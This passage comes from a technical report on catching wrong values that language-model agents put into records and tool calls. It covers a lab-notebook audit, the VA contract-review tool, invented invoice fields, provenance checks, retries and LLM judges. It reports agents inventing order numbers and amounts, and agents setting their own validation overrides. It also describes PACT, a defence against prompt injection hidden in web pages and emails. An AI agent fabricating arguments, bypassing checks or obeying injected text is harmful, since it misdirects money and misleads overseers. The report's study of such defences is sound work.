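The rule catches the last two because only the tolerance is on the wrong scale. In the coating's row, the value and the tolerance are probably wrong by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The margin is therefore a reasonable 4.8% whether the value is 319.4 metres or 319.4 nanometres.

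Penkov and Shen conclude that a unit error needs a different check, so administrators can now set a plausible minimum and maximum for each type of value. If an entry falls outside that range, the desktop program prompts the user to confirm it. The agents' interface rejects the entry unless the caller sets an override. An agent can set that override itself, so the laboratory should probably log every override.

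### What the audit found in the other entries

The audit traced eight studies from the sample to the stored numbers. A language-model coding agent compared the values with the files, and Penkov checked every row of the results. People had entered 26 values in six of the studies. Of these, 13 matched what the notebook's software read from an attached file, 4 differed, and 9 had no counterpart in any file.

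These counts don't give an error rate for the notebook, because the audit deliberately chose some of the largest studies. A difference also doesn't show which number is right. For one diamond-like carbon coating, someone had entered a hardness of 14.1 GPa and a modulus (a measure of stiffness) of 1170 GPa. When the software read the stored file again, it returned 8.97 GPa and 1330 GPa. The file or the software might have changed, or the person might have left out some measurements, and the notebook held too little information to tell which. A modulus of 1330 GPa would make the coating stiffer than diamond, so the number from the file may also be wrong.

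The agents made a different mistake in the remaining two studies. They wrote their results in free-text descriptions, with the source file named beside each number, and put no results in the table of values. One agent created 79 items and attached 397 files without filling in any value rows. The four numbers the audit spot-checked were correct, but a program that searched the table for results would have found none. This omission is much like those in document extraction.

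### A source for every value

The redesigned notebook attaches a source object to each value. In simplified form, with a made-up file number and names, the record of a layer measurement might look like this:

```json
{
  "value_type": "multilayer_period",
  "value": 4.94e-9,
  "source": {
    "kind": "Reader",
    "file_id": 212,
    "plugin": "xrr_fit",
    "plugin_version": "1.3",
    "key": "period"
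  }
}
```

"Reader" means the notebook's software extracted the number from a file, "Derived" means the server calculated it from other stored values, and "Manual" means a user typed it. If an agent or program sends a value without a source, the notebook labels it "Unknown".

If an agent leaves out a number's source, the notebook fills in "unknown" by default, which is an honest placeholder. The models in PhantomFill, by contrast, had to choose the escape value themselves. The label doesn't show whether the number is right, but it gives a reviewer a place to start checking.

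Penkov and Shen also rewrote the tool descriptions to tell agents to store results as value rows. Agents then recorded two new studies with a total of 46 values, each with a source. A separate script recalculated the values from the raw files. It reproduced 44 of them to high precision and the other two to within about 10%.

The trial shows that agents will use the source fields when their instructions require it. It is weaker evidence about errors, because those instructions also barred agents from typing in numbers themselves. A value can also be wrong even if its source record is complete. In one of the older studies, an analysis step held two files, one with a different specimen's code in its title. A value read from the wrong file would have a valid source, and rereading the file would return the same number.

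Some measurements also depend on a choice someone has to make. To measure a coating's thickness, the software compares two rectangles on a height map. In one of the new studies, the standard rectangles gave 358 nanometres for one file, while other placements gave values from 230 to 770. The notebook now saves the rectangles with the value, so a colleague can at least see and dispute the choice.

### Contracts at $34 million each

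In June 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on an AI tool for reviewing contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). An executive order had given federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, had just joined the VA team of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group. Lavingia writes in *DOGE Days* that there were over 90,000 active contracts. He finished a first version of the tool on his second day.

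The tool sent each contract to an OpenAI model twice. The first prompt, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, asked for the same ten fields for each contract, including the contract number, the vendor, a description, three dollar amounts and two true-or-false answers. The model was to write "Not found" for anything it couldn't find. The second prompt asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. Both prompts contained only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or roughly 2,500 words.

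The prompt lists its fields in plain English and includes no JSON schema, but even a strict schema would have accepted the errors. The tool listed around 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

ProPublica calls these amounts hallucinations, but its explanation suggests that most were real numbers from the wrong place. Sometimes the model read an outdated version of a contract with a much larger amount, and sometimes it took an irrelevant number from the page. Checking that the number appeared in the source wouldn't have caught these errors. Checking that it fell within a plausible range wouldn't have helped much either, because a limit high enough for the VA's large contracts would also allow $34 million.

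The repetition was easier to spot. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts add up to $37.4 billion, and counting the most common amounts would probably have exposed the problem. Better still, the program could have taken the values from USASpending, a public database of government contracts, instead of asking the model for them, just as Bob's passenger number could be taken from his airline account.

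### A verdict on an empty record

For one contract, the model wrote "not found" in every field, as the prompt allowed. In the second step, it still labeled the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was actually for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The prompt exempted maintenance of critical medical equipment, so the tool would probably have exempted the contract if it had had the right information and followed its rules.

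The escape value worked in the first step, but nothing acted on it. The second prompt allowed "N/A" only for contract modifications and had no verdict for a contract the model had no information about. A few lines of code could have skipped the second step for any record without a description and sent that record to a person.

The wrong amounts and the wrong verdicts were probably separate problems. The second prompt contained the contract's text again, and its criteria mostly concerned the type of service and mentioned price only for maintenance. An inflated value would mislead anyone who added up the possible savings, but it wouldn't necessarily have changed which contracts the tool flagged.

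### Who caught the errors, and what changed

Lavingia acknowledges the wrong amounts and says that VA staff later corrected them. The public learned of the errors because a source gave reporters the code and some of its first results. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), the reporters then went through the contracts and looked them up on public contracting websites.

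The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. That doesn't prove the tool caused the cancellations. Lavingia says that nobody terminated a contract without human review, and the VA describes several rounds of review by its own experts. It is less clear how thorough the reviews were. Before Lavingia arrived, staff who wanted to keep a contract sometimes had a few hours to respond, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters.

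The prompt contains a short list of clarifications based on past mistakes, and ProPublica found that all of them dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thinks a colleague had probably complained that the tool wasn't aggressive enough. People looking for savings will notice a contract the tool failed to flag sooner than one it flagged wrongly, so their feedback can make a tool worse. ProPublica reported that two senators later asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. The VA has declined to say whether it will keep using the tool.

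### An invoice extracted from nothing

In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes testing GPT-5.2 with a schema for invoice data. The system prompt included an instruction to leave all fields at their default values if the model couldn't extract anything meaningful. The developer then sent empty or meaningless input, which, unlike the contracts, contained nothing to extract, and the model returned a filled-in invoice.

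The instruction may have caused part of the problem. If a schema defines no defaults, the model has to supply its own. A commenter in the thread pointed out that the output contained 1970, which could pass for a default because many computer systems count time from 1 January 1970. A programmer might recognise that as a placeholder, but an accounting program would treat the invoice as an old one.

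The developer noticed the problem by looking at the output. It had appeared only in the playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out prompts, and a later attempt to reproduce it through the API failed. Nobody in the thread established why the two differed. One developer's test can't show how common the error is, and the comparison with the API is weak without a count of attempts. Usman's trials are a better guide to how often GPT-5.5, a later model, invents a value for a required field.

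The invented email address wasn't valid, although the schema gave the field the format `email`, which OpenAI lists as supported. The person who replied ran a similar schema and got the word "null" in the email field, so the decoder doesn't seem to have enforced the format in either case. A program should therefore check the format of such fields itself.

The same reply suggests giving the model two forms to choose from, one for an invoice and one that reports insufficient information. OpenAI doesn't allow such a choice at the top level of a schema, so it has to sit inside a field:

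```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "result": {
      "anyOf": [
        { "$ref": "#/$defs/invoice" },
        { "$ref": "#/$defs/insufficient_info" }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["result"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

(The full schema would also define the two forms under `$defs`.)

Another reply in *Structured output generating meaningless data*, dated 21 April 2026, proposes requiring a status field and allowing null in every extracted field. This design also handles a real invoice that lacks an email address, which the two forms alone do not. However, the model can produce contradictory output, such as a status of insufficient information alongside an invoice number. A developer can combine the two designs by allowing null inside the invoice form. The program can check for empty input before it calls the model.

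## Checks computed by code

Checking for empty input takes one line of code and no second model. Other code checks can find wrong values in a filled-in record. They differ mainly in how much information they require beyond the record. A rule that compares two fields uses only the record, while confirming that a payment went through requires access to the payment system.

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes, "I'd like a refund for the lamp, please." An agent looks up the account and finds two orders, number 58213 for a lamp at $120 and number 58107 for a fan at $40. It then writes this call:

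```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "58160",
    "amount": 40.00,
    "reason": "damaged",
    "reason_quote": "it arrived broken"
  }
}
```

The order number is made up, the amount is the price of the fan, and the customer gave no reason. The call still passes a schema that requires a five-digit string, a positive number, one of the shop's reason codes and a quotation. The table shows the result each of six checks would give for this call.

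| Check | Order number | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules between fields, plausible ranges | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Source check | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Stopped |
| Database lookup | Stopped | Passes | Passes |
| Provenance | Stopped | Stopped, with an added rule | Undecided |
| Comparison across records | Passes | Passes | Flagged after many refunds |
| Reading back the state | Found after the refund | Passes | Passes |

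### Rules between fields and plausible ranges

JSON Schema's standard keywords can't compare two fields, but a few lines of code can. The Acme invoice lists $300 for widgets and a $200 setup fee, for a total of $500. If each line item in the output has an amount, code can add up the amounts and compare the sum with the total. The sum is $300 if the model leaves out the setup fee, and $1,000 if it adds "Total: $500.00" as a third item. The check therefore catches both the missing item and the extra one, even though the extra one is copied from the invoice. It doesn't check names, so a record that wrongly lists Acme as the supplier still passes.

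Checking values against a plausible range catches those that are wrong by a large factor, like the laboratory notebook's coating of 319.4 metres, but misses any wrong value inside the range. In the refund call, a limit of $500 allows $40, and the quotation the model wrote satisfies a rule that every "damaged" refund must include one.

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest rules of this kind in a simulated environment where an agent can try out tool calls before making real ones. The environment's validator checks that the tool exists and that the arguments satisfy the tool's schema. On single calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the validator caught every syntactic error and accepted every correct call.

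That score is not very impressive, because syntactic errors are almost by definition schema violations, and constrained decoding would prevent most of them. In one of Gecko's examples, the value "Apple Inc." passes the type rule for a stock symbol because the definition requires only a string. Gecko uses a language model to check such cases. Removing the whole validator, including that model, lowered GPT-4o's success on longer tasks only from 72.0% to 70.5%.

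Rules that compare fields have no general detection rate because each rule depends on the document it is written for. An invoice total is worth checking because the invoice contains the same information twice, but many documents have no such repetition.

### The source check

*Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026) describes a writing tool that uses a source check. A student submits an essay, and GPT-5.6 returns questions about weak points in the argument. Each question can include an excerpt from the essay, which the page highlights. The model could invent an excerpt, so the server compares each one with the essay and silently drops any that is not an exact substring. The student still sees the question, but without a highlight.

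Searching the essay for the exact text of each excerpt catches invented quotations. It misses a real sentence attached to the wrong question, for example when the model writes a question about a counterargument but quotes the thesis. It also rejects some good excerpts, because a model that corrects a student's spelling mistake while copying produces a string that no longer matches.

Losing a highlight does little harm, but an equally strict check on Barali and Paudel's lists would have rejected about a fifth of the true items and still passed about two thirds of the grounded padding. Ignoring differences in spacing, capitals and quotation marks would save some of the true items but would not catch any more of the padding.

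Bi and colleagues give no detection rate for the check. A developer who copies the design should at least count the dropped excerpts, because if the server discards them silently, the developer can't tell when a new model version starts inventing more.

In the refund call, the words "it arrived broken" don't occur in the customer's message, so the program rejects the reason. This works only because the schema requires a quotation. Searching the message for the value "damaged" would be unreliable, because it is one of the shop's own codes and a customer with a broken lamp might never use the word. The check would pass if the model had quoted "a refund for the lamp", which is in the message but doesn't support the reason. The order number and the amount aren't in the message even when they are right, so searching for them there would be useless.

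### Looking up identifiers

A lookup checks whether an identifier exists in a catalogue or database. In *SAP*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) show two errors that this catches, both of which appeared when they turned off parts of their own system. In one, an agent tried to copy `route.js` when the folder contained `routes.js`. In the other, it tried to message user USR009, who didn't exist. Both calls failed when the tool ran, so the tool acted as the lookup. These are single examples without a detection rate.

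A lookup can't catch a wrong identifier that belongs to another real record. These errors get through more often when a larger share of the possible identifiers is in use. If a shop has used 30,000 of the 100,000 possible five-digit order numbers, a random five-digit number will match a real order 30% of the time. A number made up by a model probably matches more often, because models imitate numbers in their context and shops tend to number orders consecutively. If 58107 and 58213 are real orders, any number between them probably is too, so a wrong answer of 58160 would pass a check that only confirms the order exists.

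Checking that the order belongs to this customer is better than checking it against the list of all orders. This customer has only two orders, and 58160 is neither of them. A list of stock symbols has the same weakness as the list of all orders, because it would reject "Apple Inc." but accept Microsoft's symbol where Apple's was correct.

Once the program has found an order, it can check other fields against it. OrderBench's proposed verifier would similarly check orders against a restaurant's menu and stock. The shop could reject any refund larger than the price of the order. But if it allows partial refunds, an incorrect refund of $40 for a $120 lamp would pass this check even after the model has corrected the order number.

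### Tracing each argument to its source

Provenance checks trace where a value came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a system that does this for tool calls. PACT is designed to stop attacks in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions for the agent, but tracing values can also catch accidental errors.

PACT gives every argument a role. An email's recipient is a target, because it determines where the action goes, and the body is content. Text from a web page may fill the body, since the user may have asked for a summary of that page, but it may not set the recipient. PACT ranks sources by trust, with constants set by the developer at the top, then the user, then results of internal tools, and finally external material such as web pages.

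Before each call, a resolver determines the source of every argument:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user entered earlier or a trusted constant, it takes the label of that source.
2. Otherwise, if it exactly matches a field or identifier in an earlier tool result, it takes the label of that field.
3. Otherwise, if it is a recognisable transformation of known values, it takes their combined label.
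4. Otherwise, if the argument directs the action, as a recipient, a command or a password does, the value gets a low-trust label.
5. Any other argument goes to a language model for classification, and it gets a conservative label if the model is unsure.

The last step does need a model, but the arguments that could do the most damage never reach it. Combining labels follows a simple rule. If two values have sources *O₁* and *O₂* and trust levels *τ₁* and *τ₂*, a value made from both has

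$$O = O_1 \cup O_2, \qquad \tau = \min(\tau_1, \tau_2)$$

A summary of a web page therefore keeps the web page among its sources, however many tools it passes through afterwards.

In the refund call, the order number 58160 matches nothing the customer wrote or a tool returned. It also directs the refund, so the resolver gives it low trust and the program blocks the call. Bob's passenger number, 123456789, would fail the same way. The amount is harder to catch because 40.00 exactly matches the total of order 58107, so the resolver would correctly label it a tool result. The shop can add a rule that the order number and the amount must come from the same record, which stops the amount even after the model has corrected the order number. The refund reason, "damaged", matches nothing either, but it doesn't direct the refund, so it goes to the model.

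Exact matching also produces coincidental matches. If the customer had written that the lamp was 40 days old, the 40 would match the customer's words and get a higher trust level than a tool result. Short numbers and yes-or-no values match something in most conversations. Exact matching also fails to catch real values that the agent takes from the wrong place, like the outputs of irrelevant functions that GPT-5 passed on in Maekawa and colleagues' test.

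A correct source doesn't show that the person was entitled to the action either. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, keep separate records of where content came from and who passed authority to whom. If a customer requests a refund using a neighbour's order number, the source of the number is clear, but only a lookup of the order's owner would stop the refund.

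On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic set-up assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source 77.4% of the time. In a seven-day trial with 280 calls, it blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 ordinary calls. With so few calls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.4%.

PACT reduced task completion much more on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 59.8% of the ordinary tasks without PACT and 46.4% with it, a loss of 13 tasks out of 97. AgentDojo may be the better guide for agents that act on what they read, since routine calls rarely test the checks. Fan and colleagues tested only attacks, so nobody knows what share of invented arguments PACT would catch when there is no attacker.

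### Provenance in training data

Tian and colleagues use provenance earlier, when they generate conversations for training models to call tools. Their program declares the source of every argument before a model fills in the value, using these labels:

| Label | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| `initial_state` | The data the environment starts with, such as an existing file or account |
| `prev_output` | A field that a tool returned in an earlier turn |
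| `self_create` | A new value that the user introduces in this turn |
| `prev_user_msg` | Something the user said in an earlier turn |
| `fallback` | A substitute, when the declared source turns out to be unusable |

When the program uses a fallback, it also records the source it originally declared, so a developer can see where the plan failed.

The labels made the data more useful for training. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 30.4% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard after training on labelled data and 24.0% after training on data without labels. Removing the labels raised the share of generated conversations that passed validation from 89% to 92%, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the worse data. In the conversations without labels, no argument reused an earlier tool result, so the generator had probably produced easier calls.

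Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still invent a value labelled `self_create`, since there is no earlier source to compare it with. This does little harm in their data, because the program writes the user's message after the call and includes the new value in it. With a live agent, the user's message comes before the call, so if the agent labels 123456789 as something the user has just said, the program has to search the message for that number.

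### One value in too many records

Some wrong values look fine until someone counts them, like the $34 million that the Veterans Affairs tool assigned to about 1,100 contracts.

Data-quality researchers described this pattern long before people used language models to fill in forms. *The Problem of Disguised Missing Data* (Pearson, 2006) defines disguised missing data as missing information recorded as an ordinary, valid-looking value. For example, people who don't want to give their date of birth on a web form may leave it at 1 January, and the database then shows far too many people born on that day.

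The simplest check counts how often each value occurs in a field. If every person should have a different value, such as a passenger number, a value shared by two people is suspicious. A field with only a few permitted values needs a baseline for comparison. If the shop's staff recorded "damaged" for 20% of refunds and the agent records it for 70%, the agent may be using it as a default, although a bad batch of lamps could also explain the increase.

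*Cleaning Disguised Missing Data* (Hua and Pei, 2007) proposes a way to distinguish these cases without domain knowledge. When a value stands in for missing information, many of the records that contain it look like a random sample of the whole table. Real damage should cluster in lamps and glassware, so if cushions make up 15% of all refunds and also 15% of those marked "damaged", then "damaged" is probably a default. A later tool, FAHES (2018), also searches for values that look unlike the rest of their column.

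Counting repeated values misses a default that changes with the record. In the first section, a model invented a due date thirty days after the invoice date. Across a thousand invoices, the due dates would vary and only the thirty-day gap would repeat, so a developer would have to think of counting the gaps.

The method also can't stop the refund call in the example, because it looks at a distribution across many records and the call is only one. By the time the pattern shows up, the shop has paid out the money. These methods come from work on databases that people filled in, and how well they find a language model's defaults still seems unclear.

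### Reading back the state

After a call, a program can fetch the affected records and compare them with what should have changed. τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service agent benchmark τ-bench, scores agents largely this way. According to Zhang and colleagues, each task has an annotated goal state for the database. A run succeeds only if the final database matches that state and the agent has given the customer all the required information. Because the scoring checks the database for changes rather than relying on the conversation, an agent gets no credit for announcing a refund it never made.

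GPT-5.5 passed 85.1% of the runs in the benchmark's shop and 86.0% in its airline, so about one run in seven ended with a wrong database or missing information. The benchmark checks only the final state, so an agent could refund the wrong order, reverse the refund and still pass. The Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks compare the state after every turn and would catch more of these temporary errors.

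Outside a test, nobody has written down the goal state, so the shop's program can only compare the database with the call. For instance, it can require that exactly one of this customer's orders now shows a refund of the requested amount. This check catches a double refund after a time-out. It also catches the made-up order number, because the $40 went to someone else's order and neither of the customer's own orders changed. It misses the wrong amount, because the call and the database both show $40.

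Reading back the result of an action comes too late if the action can't be undone. A database can often make a change provisionally and cancel it if a check fails, and Tian and colleagues use a similar rollback when a generated call goes wrong. An email or a card payment can't be rolled back this way. Gecko simulates risky calls before making the real ones, but a language model writes the simulated results, which may differ from what the real system would do. In the airline tests, Gecko therefore ran the 6 of 12 tools that only read data against the real database and simulated the rest.

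### Reject, ask or retry

How a program should respond to a failed check depends on why the value was wrong. If only the customer knows the right value, the program should ask the customer. If the right value is already in the conversation and the model miscopied it, another attempt may succeed. If the shop's rules forbid the refund, the program should reject the call, since another attempt could succeed only if the model changed the facts.

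Each field in the refund call needs a different response. For the order number, the program can ask the customer to confirm the lamp order, or show the model the two valid numbers. Code can read the amount, $120, from the order, so the program shouldn't ask anyone for it. For the reason field, the shop could add a value such as "not_stated" and pay the refund.

Developers who retry have to decide whether to show the model its error. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, January 2026) tested both options on models playing search games under a schema. In one game, a model explores a tree and may only ask about a node next to one it has already visited, so a request for a distant node satisfies the schema but breaks the rules. The program first repeated its prompt without mentioning the error, up to 20 times per game. If errors persisted, it allowed up to 5 more attempts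 with an error message. The paper reports that retrying without the message worked better, because models that saw their error often repeated the invalid request.

They give no figures for this, and the remark concerns games in which a legal move is usually easy to find. The method also depends on some randomness in the model's output, because a model that always picks the most probable token would tend to return the same invalid request every time. Where they could set the temperature, they used one that allows variation.

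Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on longer tasks. The table compares Gecko, which lets a model revise its plan after feedback, with methods that sample several answers without feedback.

| Method | Airline tasks, GPT-5-mini | Multi-turn tasks, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Best of three answers | 58.5% | 63.0% |
| Majority vote among five answers | 59.0% | 66.0% |
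| Up to three retries with Gecko's feedback | 65.0% | 72.0% |

Besides an error message, Gecko's feedback includes simulated results and a list of goals the agent hasn't reached. The two findings are probably compatible. Sampling again helps when the model knows enough but made a mistake, and feedback helps when it lacks information. On simple calls, allowing three retries raised accuracy from 92.25% to 96.5% but increased the average time per task from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds. The first retry produced most of the accuracy gain.

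Any retry weakens the check that triggered it. Let *r* be the probability that a wrong value passes, and suppose the model invents a new value on each of *k* retries. The check stops the error only if every attempt fails, which has probability

$$(1 - r)^{k+1}$$

With the shop's 30,000 order numbers, *r* is 0.3. A single lookup stops 70% of made-up numbers, but with three retries it stops only 24%, because the model gets four chances to match a real order. If the lookup accepts only the customer's own two orders, *r* is about 0.00002 and retries do almost no harm. Re-asking for a longer list did so much damage in the Padding to k experiment because a made-up entry nearly always satisfies a minimum length. Retries are therefore safe only when the check rejects nearly all made-up values, whether or not the model sees the error.

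### Who writes the rules and keeps them current

Developers have to write plausible ranges and rules between fields for every domain, and these go out of date. This is much less true of the other checks. A source check works on an essay and on a contract without changes, and Hua and Pei designed their method to need no domain knowledge.

The work needed for provenance checks seems manageable. Setting up PACT's rules for the 15 tools in the seven-day trial took 75 minutes, or five minutes per tool. A program can also draft the rules from the tools' definitions, but it got 87.1% of roles right, so a person should still review the arguments that move money.

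Random mistakes in the rules matter less than systematic ones. Fan and colleagues tested this by deliberately corrupting PACT's roles. With 20% of the roles wrong at random, the system still stopped 90.5% of attacks and allowed 91.0% of legitimate actions. When they labelled every target as content, it stopped only 40% of attacks. A developer could cause a similar failure by misunderstanding what one kind of argument does and repeating the mistake for every tool.

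A lookup in the live order database stays current, unlike a saved list. When a rule has to contain a fixed number, its failures are easy to notice only if the rule is too strict. A $500 refund limit will block valid refunds if the shop starts selling $900 sofas, and customers will complain. If the shop instead stops selling anything above $50, the limit will let through absurdly large refunds and nobody will hear about it.

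A rule can also be wrong from the start, like the airline baggage check that mostly blocked correct calls. Programmers can test rules as they test other code. They can keep a file of calls that should pass and calls that should fail, including every error that has slipped through before, and rerun the rules on these calls whenever a rule, a tool or the model changes.

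## Language models as checkers of field values

Code has little to check a value against when the field holds a judgement, such as the reason for a refund. A customer may write that the lamp "came out of the box in two pieces", and no list of phrases would cover every way to describe a broken lamp. Summaries, ticket categories and inferred arguments pose the same problem. PACT, the provenance system, sends inferred arguments to a language model. Engineers call a model in this role a judge.

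The judge usually receives the conversation, the field's description from the schema and the proposed value, and returns a score. In benchmarks it often also receives the correct answer. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) gives GPT-4o-mini the user's query, the agent's call and a reference call, and asks it to compare the meaning of the arguments and ignore their format. A live agent has no reference call, so the judge has to work out the correct value itself.

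Gecko's optional check of meaning works without a reference. Zhang and colleagues report that it accepted every correct argument and caught 71% of semantic errors with GPT-4o as the judge, 69% with GPT-4.1-nano and 63% with Qwen-2.5-7B. The lack of false alarms is probably due in part to the prompt's instruction to treat a value as valid when in doubt. The prompt's rules cover only the schema's descriptions and common sense, so a $40 refund for a $120 lamp would probably pass. One of its examples of common sense, that a clock hour lies between 0 and 12, could lead a judge to reject 17:00.

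### Correct values that judges reject

Judges also reject correct values. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is renting a car and requests details of vehicle 657356933. The ID is correct because an earlier search returned it. But it appears 2,946 characters into the search result, and the judge receives only the first 1,000. All four judges shown in the example reject the ID.

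Ma and colleagues cut the judge's input on purpose, because deployed agents also shorten or drop old tool results. They sort argument values by where they come from:

| Path | Source of the value |
|---|---|
| Visible | The user's messages, or the earlier calls and results that the judge can see |
| History-only | An earlier step, or part of one, that the judge's input leaves out |
| Format | Text in the history, after a change such as rewriting a date |
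| Default | The schema's default, for an argument the user didn't mention |
| No source | None of these, as with many inferred values |

For each judge they set a threshold at which it accepts 80% of all correct values. If *A(p)* is the share of correct values on path *p* that the judge then accepts, the derivation gap is

$$\text{Gap}(p) = A(\text{visible}) - A(p)$$

Two of the seven judges tested, CLM and Jev, are models built to return a probability instead of text. The other five are open Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Their score for a value is the probability that they answer "Yes" when asked whether it is correct. The table gives the gap on the most important path in each benchmark.

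| Benchmark | Calls | Path | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-RewardBench | 630 single requests, each with a right call and a model's wrong call | Default | 14–51 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 347 right and 644 wrong calls from multi-step tasks | History-only | 56–81 |
| FinTrace | 2,334 right calls for financial queries, and as many with one argument altered by a rule | No source | 23–32 |

The gap for history-only values is unsurprising, since the judge can't see where they came from. The gap for defaults is harder to explain, because FC-RewardBench cuts nothing from the judge's input and the default is in the schema. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest judge, accepted 87% of correct visible values but only 51% of correct defaults, even though 77% of the default values in the test were right, compared with 75% of the visible ones. On FinTrace, only 45% of the values without a source were right, so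 there was a statistical reason to accept them less often.

One request asks about Adriel's internships without naming an organisation, so the correct organisation value is the schema's default, "Not specified". Ma and colleagues added a line to such inputs that repeated the default and listed any related words in the request. This changed how often judges accepted correct defaults by at most 6.2 points. Judges accepted far more of them, 73 to 88%, when the added text explained why the default applied.

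"Not specified" is also a placeholder, but an accurate one when the source doesn't give the value. A developer who gives a model escape values like this and then adds a judge should test whether the judge rejects them.

### A wrong value in view

Ma and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well a judge separates correct values from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

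In a controlled test, they took 257 requests and moved one value from each into the result of an added earlier call. That result lists eight entries, and only the right one has the attribute given in the request. In one version, the right entry comes second, where the judge can see it. In the other, it comes last, beyond the 1,000-character cut, while a wrong entry stays in view. The last two columns show the second version with the missing information restored in two ways, using either the uncut history or DeRef (explained below).

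| Judge | Source visible | Source buried | Buried, full history | Buried, DeRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 91.9% | 43.7% | not tested | 98.4% |
| Jev | 99.9% | 45.0% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 39.8% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.6% | 49.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

A judge that accounted for its missing information would score both values about equally, giving an AUROC near 50%. When Ma and colleagues compared the hidden right value only with the visible wrong one, AUROC fell to between 27% and 40%. The judges tended to score the wrong value higher, even though it belonged to an entry without the requested attribute.

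Any extra text might change a judge's scores, so Ma and colleagues also ran a test with a placebo. They took 167 correct FinTrace values whose source step lay outside the judge's input. In one version they put that step back, and in the other they inserted a different step of the same kind and similar length that didn't contain the value. The real source raised the scores of correct values by 6 to 14 points more than the placebo did. The scores of wrong values in the same conversations moved by at most 3.5 points. So the source itself matters, though much less than the controlled test might suggest.

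### Deriving the answer before judging it

DeRef, short for "derived reference", gives the judge a written answer to compare with the proposed value:

1. A second model, the deriver, reads the full history and the function's schema. It doesn't see the proposed value.
2. For each argument, the deriver writes what the value should be and where it comes from, in at most three sentences. If the history doesn't settle the value, it writes that instead.
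3. The program adds this text to the judge's usual shortened input.
4. The judge scores the proposed value as before.

Ma and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B as the deriver for every judge. The table gives AUROC on the three original benchmarks, first without DeRef and then with it.

| Judge | FC-RewardBench | ComplexFuncBench | FinTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 72.5% → 89.6% | 63.4% → 85.6% | 83.4% → 89.1% |
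| Jev | 90.8% → 93.3% | 75.0% → 88.7% | 89.1% → 93.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.8% → 89.5% | 66.8% → 83.1% | 85.2% → 92.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 92.0% → 93.4% | 78.9% → 95.1% | 89.3% → 92.3% |

These gains are smaller than in the controlled test but more relevant to a developer, because the requests weren't built to mislead the judge. The full history worked as well as DeRef in the controlled test, but on ComplexFuncBench it raised Qwen3.8-27B only to 85.5% and left Qwen3-8B almost unchanged, so judges often fail to find the right value even when they have all the text.

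Some of the benefit comes from having any reference at all. RevisEval, an older method that revises the proposed call and uses the result as the reference, scored on average only 1.5 to 2.4 points below DeRef. But the revising model is given the proposed value and may leave it in place. When the proposed value was wrong, the revising model kept it in 21% of cases on FC-RewardBench, whereas DeRef's deriver arrived at the same wrong value in 8%.

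For about a third of the arguments on ComplexFuncBench, a parser could find no single expected value in the deriver's text, so a program could not replace the judge by checking whether the expected and proposed values matched. On those arguments, the judge's AUROC was 83% when it could use the rest of the deriver's explanation, compared with 60% when it was told only that the value was undetermined.

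A program also has to accept or reject a whole call. If errors were independent, a threshold that rejects a fifth of correct values would reject about two thirds of correct calls with five arguments (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). When Ma and colleagues scored each ComplexFuncBench call by its weakest part, AUROC was only 53 to 69% without DeRef and 67 to 86% with it. Even with DeRef, the judge's scores seem too unreliable to block calls on their own, but they could help decide which calls a person should review.

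### The model's confidence and repeated runs

Estimating the extracting model's confidence takes less compute. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested this approach on invoice fields that GPT-4o had filled in, about 27% of them incorrectly. Some confidence signals need no training. For others, Kumar trained a classifier on 1,072 labelled fields and tested it on 267 more.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
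| The confidence the model states when asked | 69.2% |
| The average probability of the value's tokens | 70.5% |
| Agreement among five runs | 74.4% |
| Classifier using token probabilities | 88.0% |
| Classifier using text-recognition signals | 89.6% |
| Classifier using all signals | 92.8% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the first three signals accepted almost every field, right or wrong. Kumar's explanation is that many errors start in the document. If the scanning software misreads a digit, the model can copy the wrong digit with complete confidence, possibly in all five runs.

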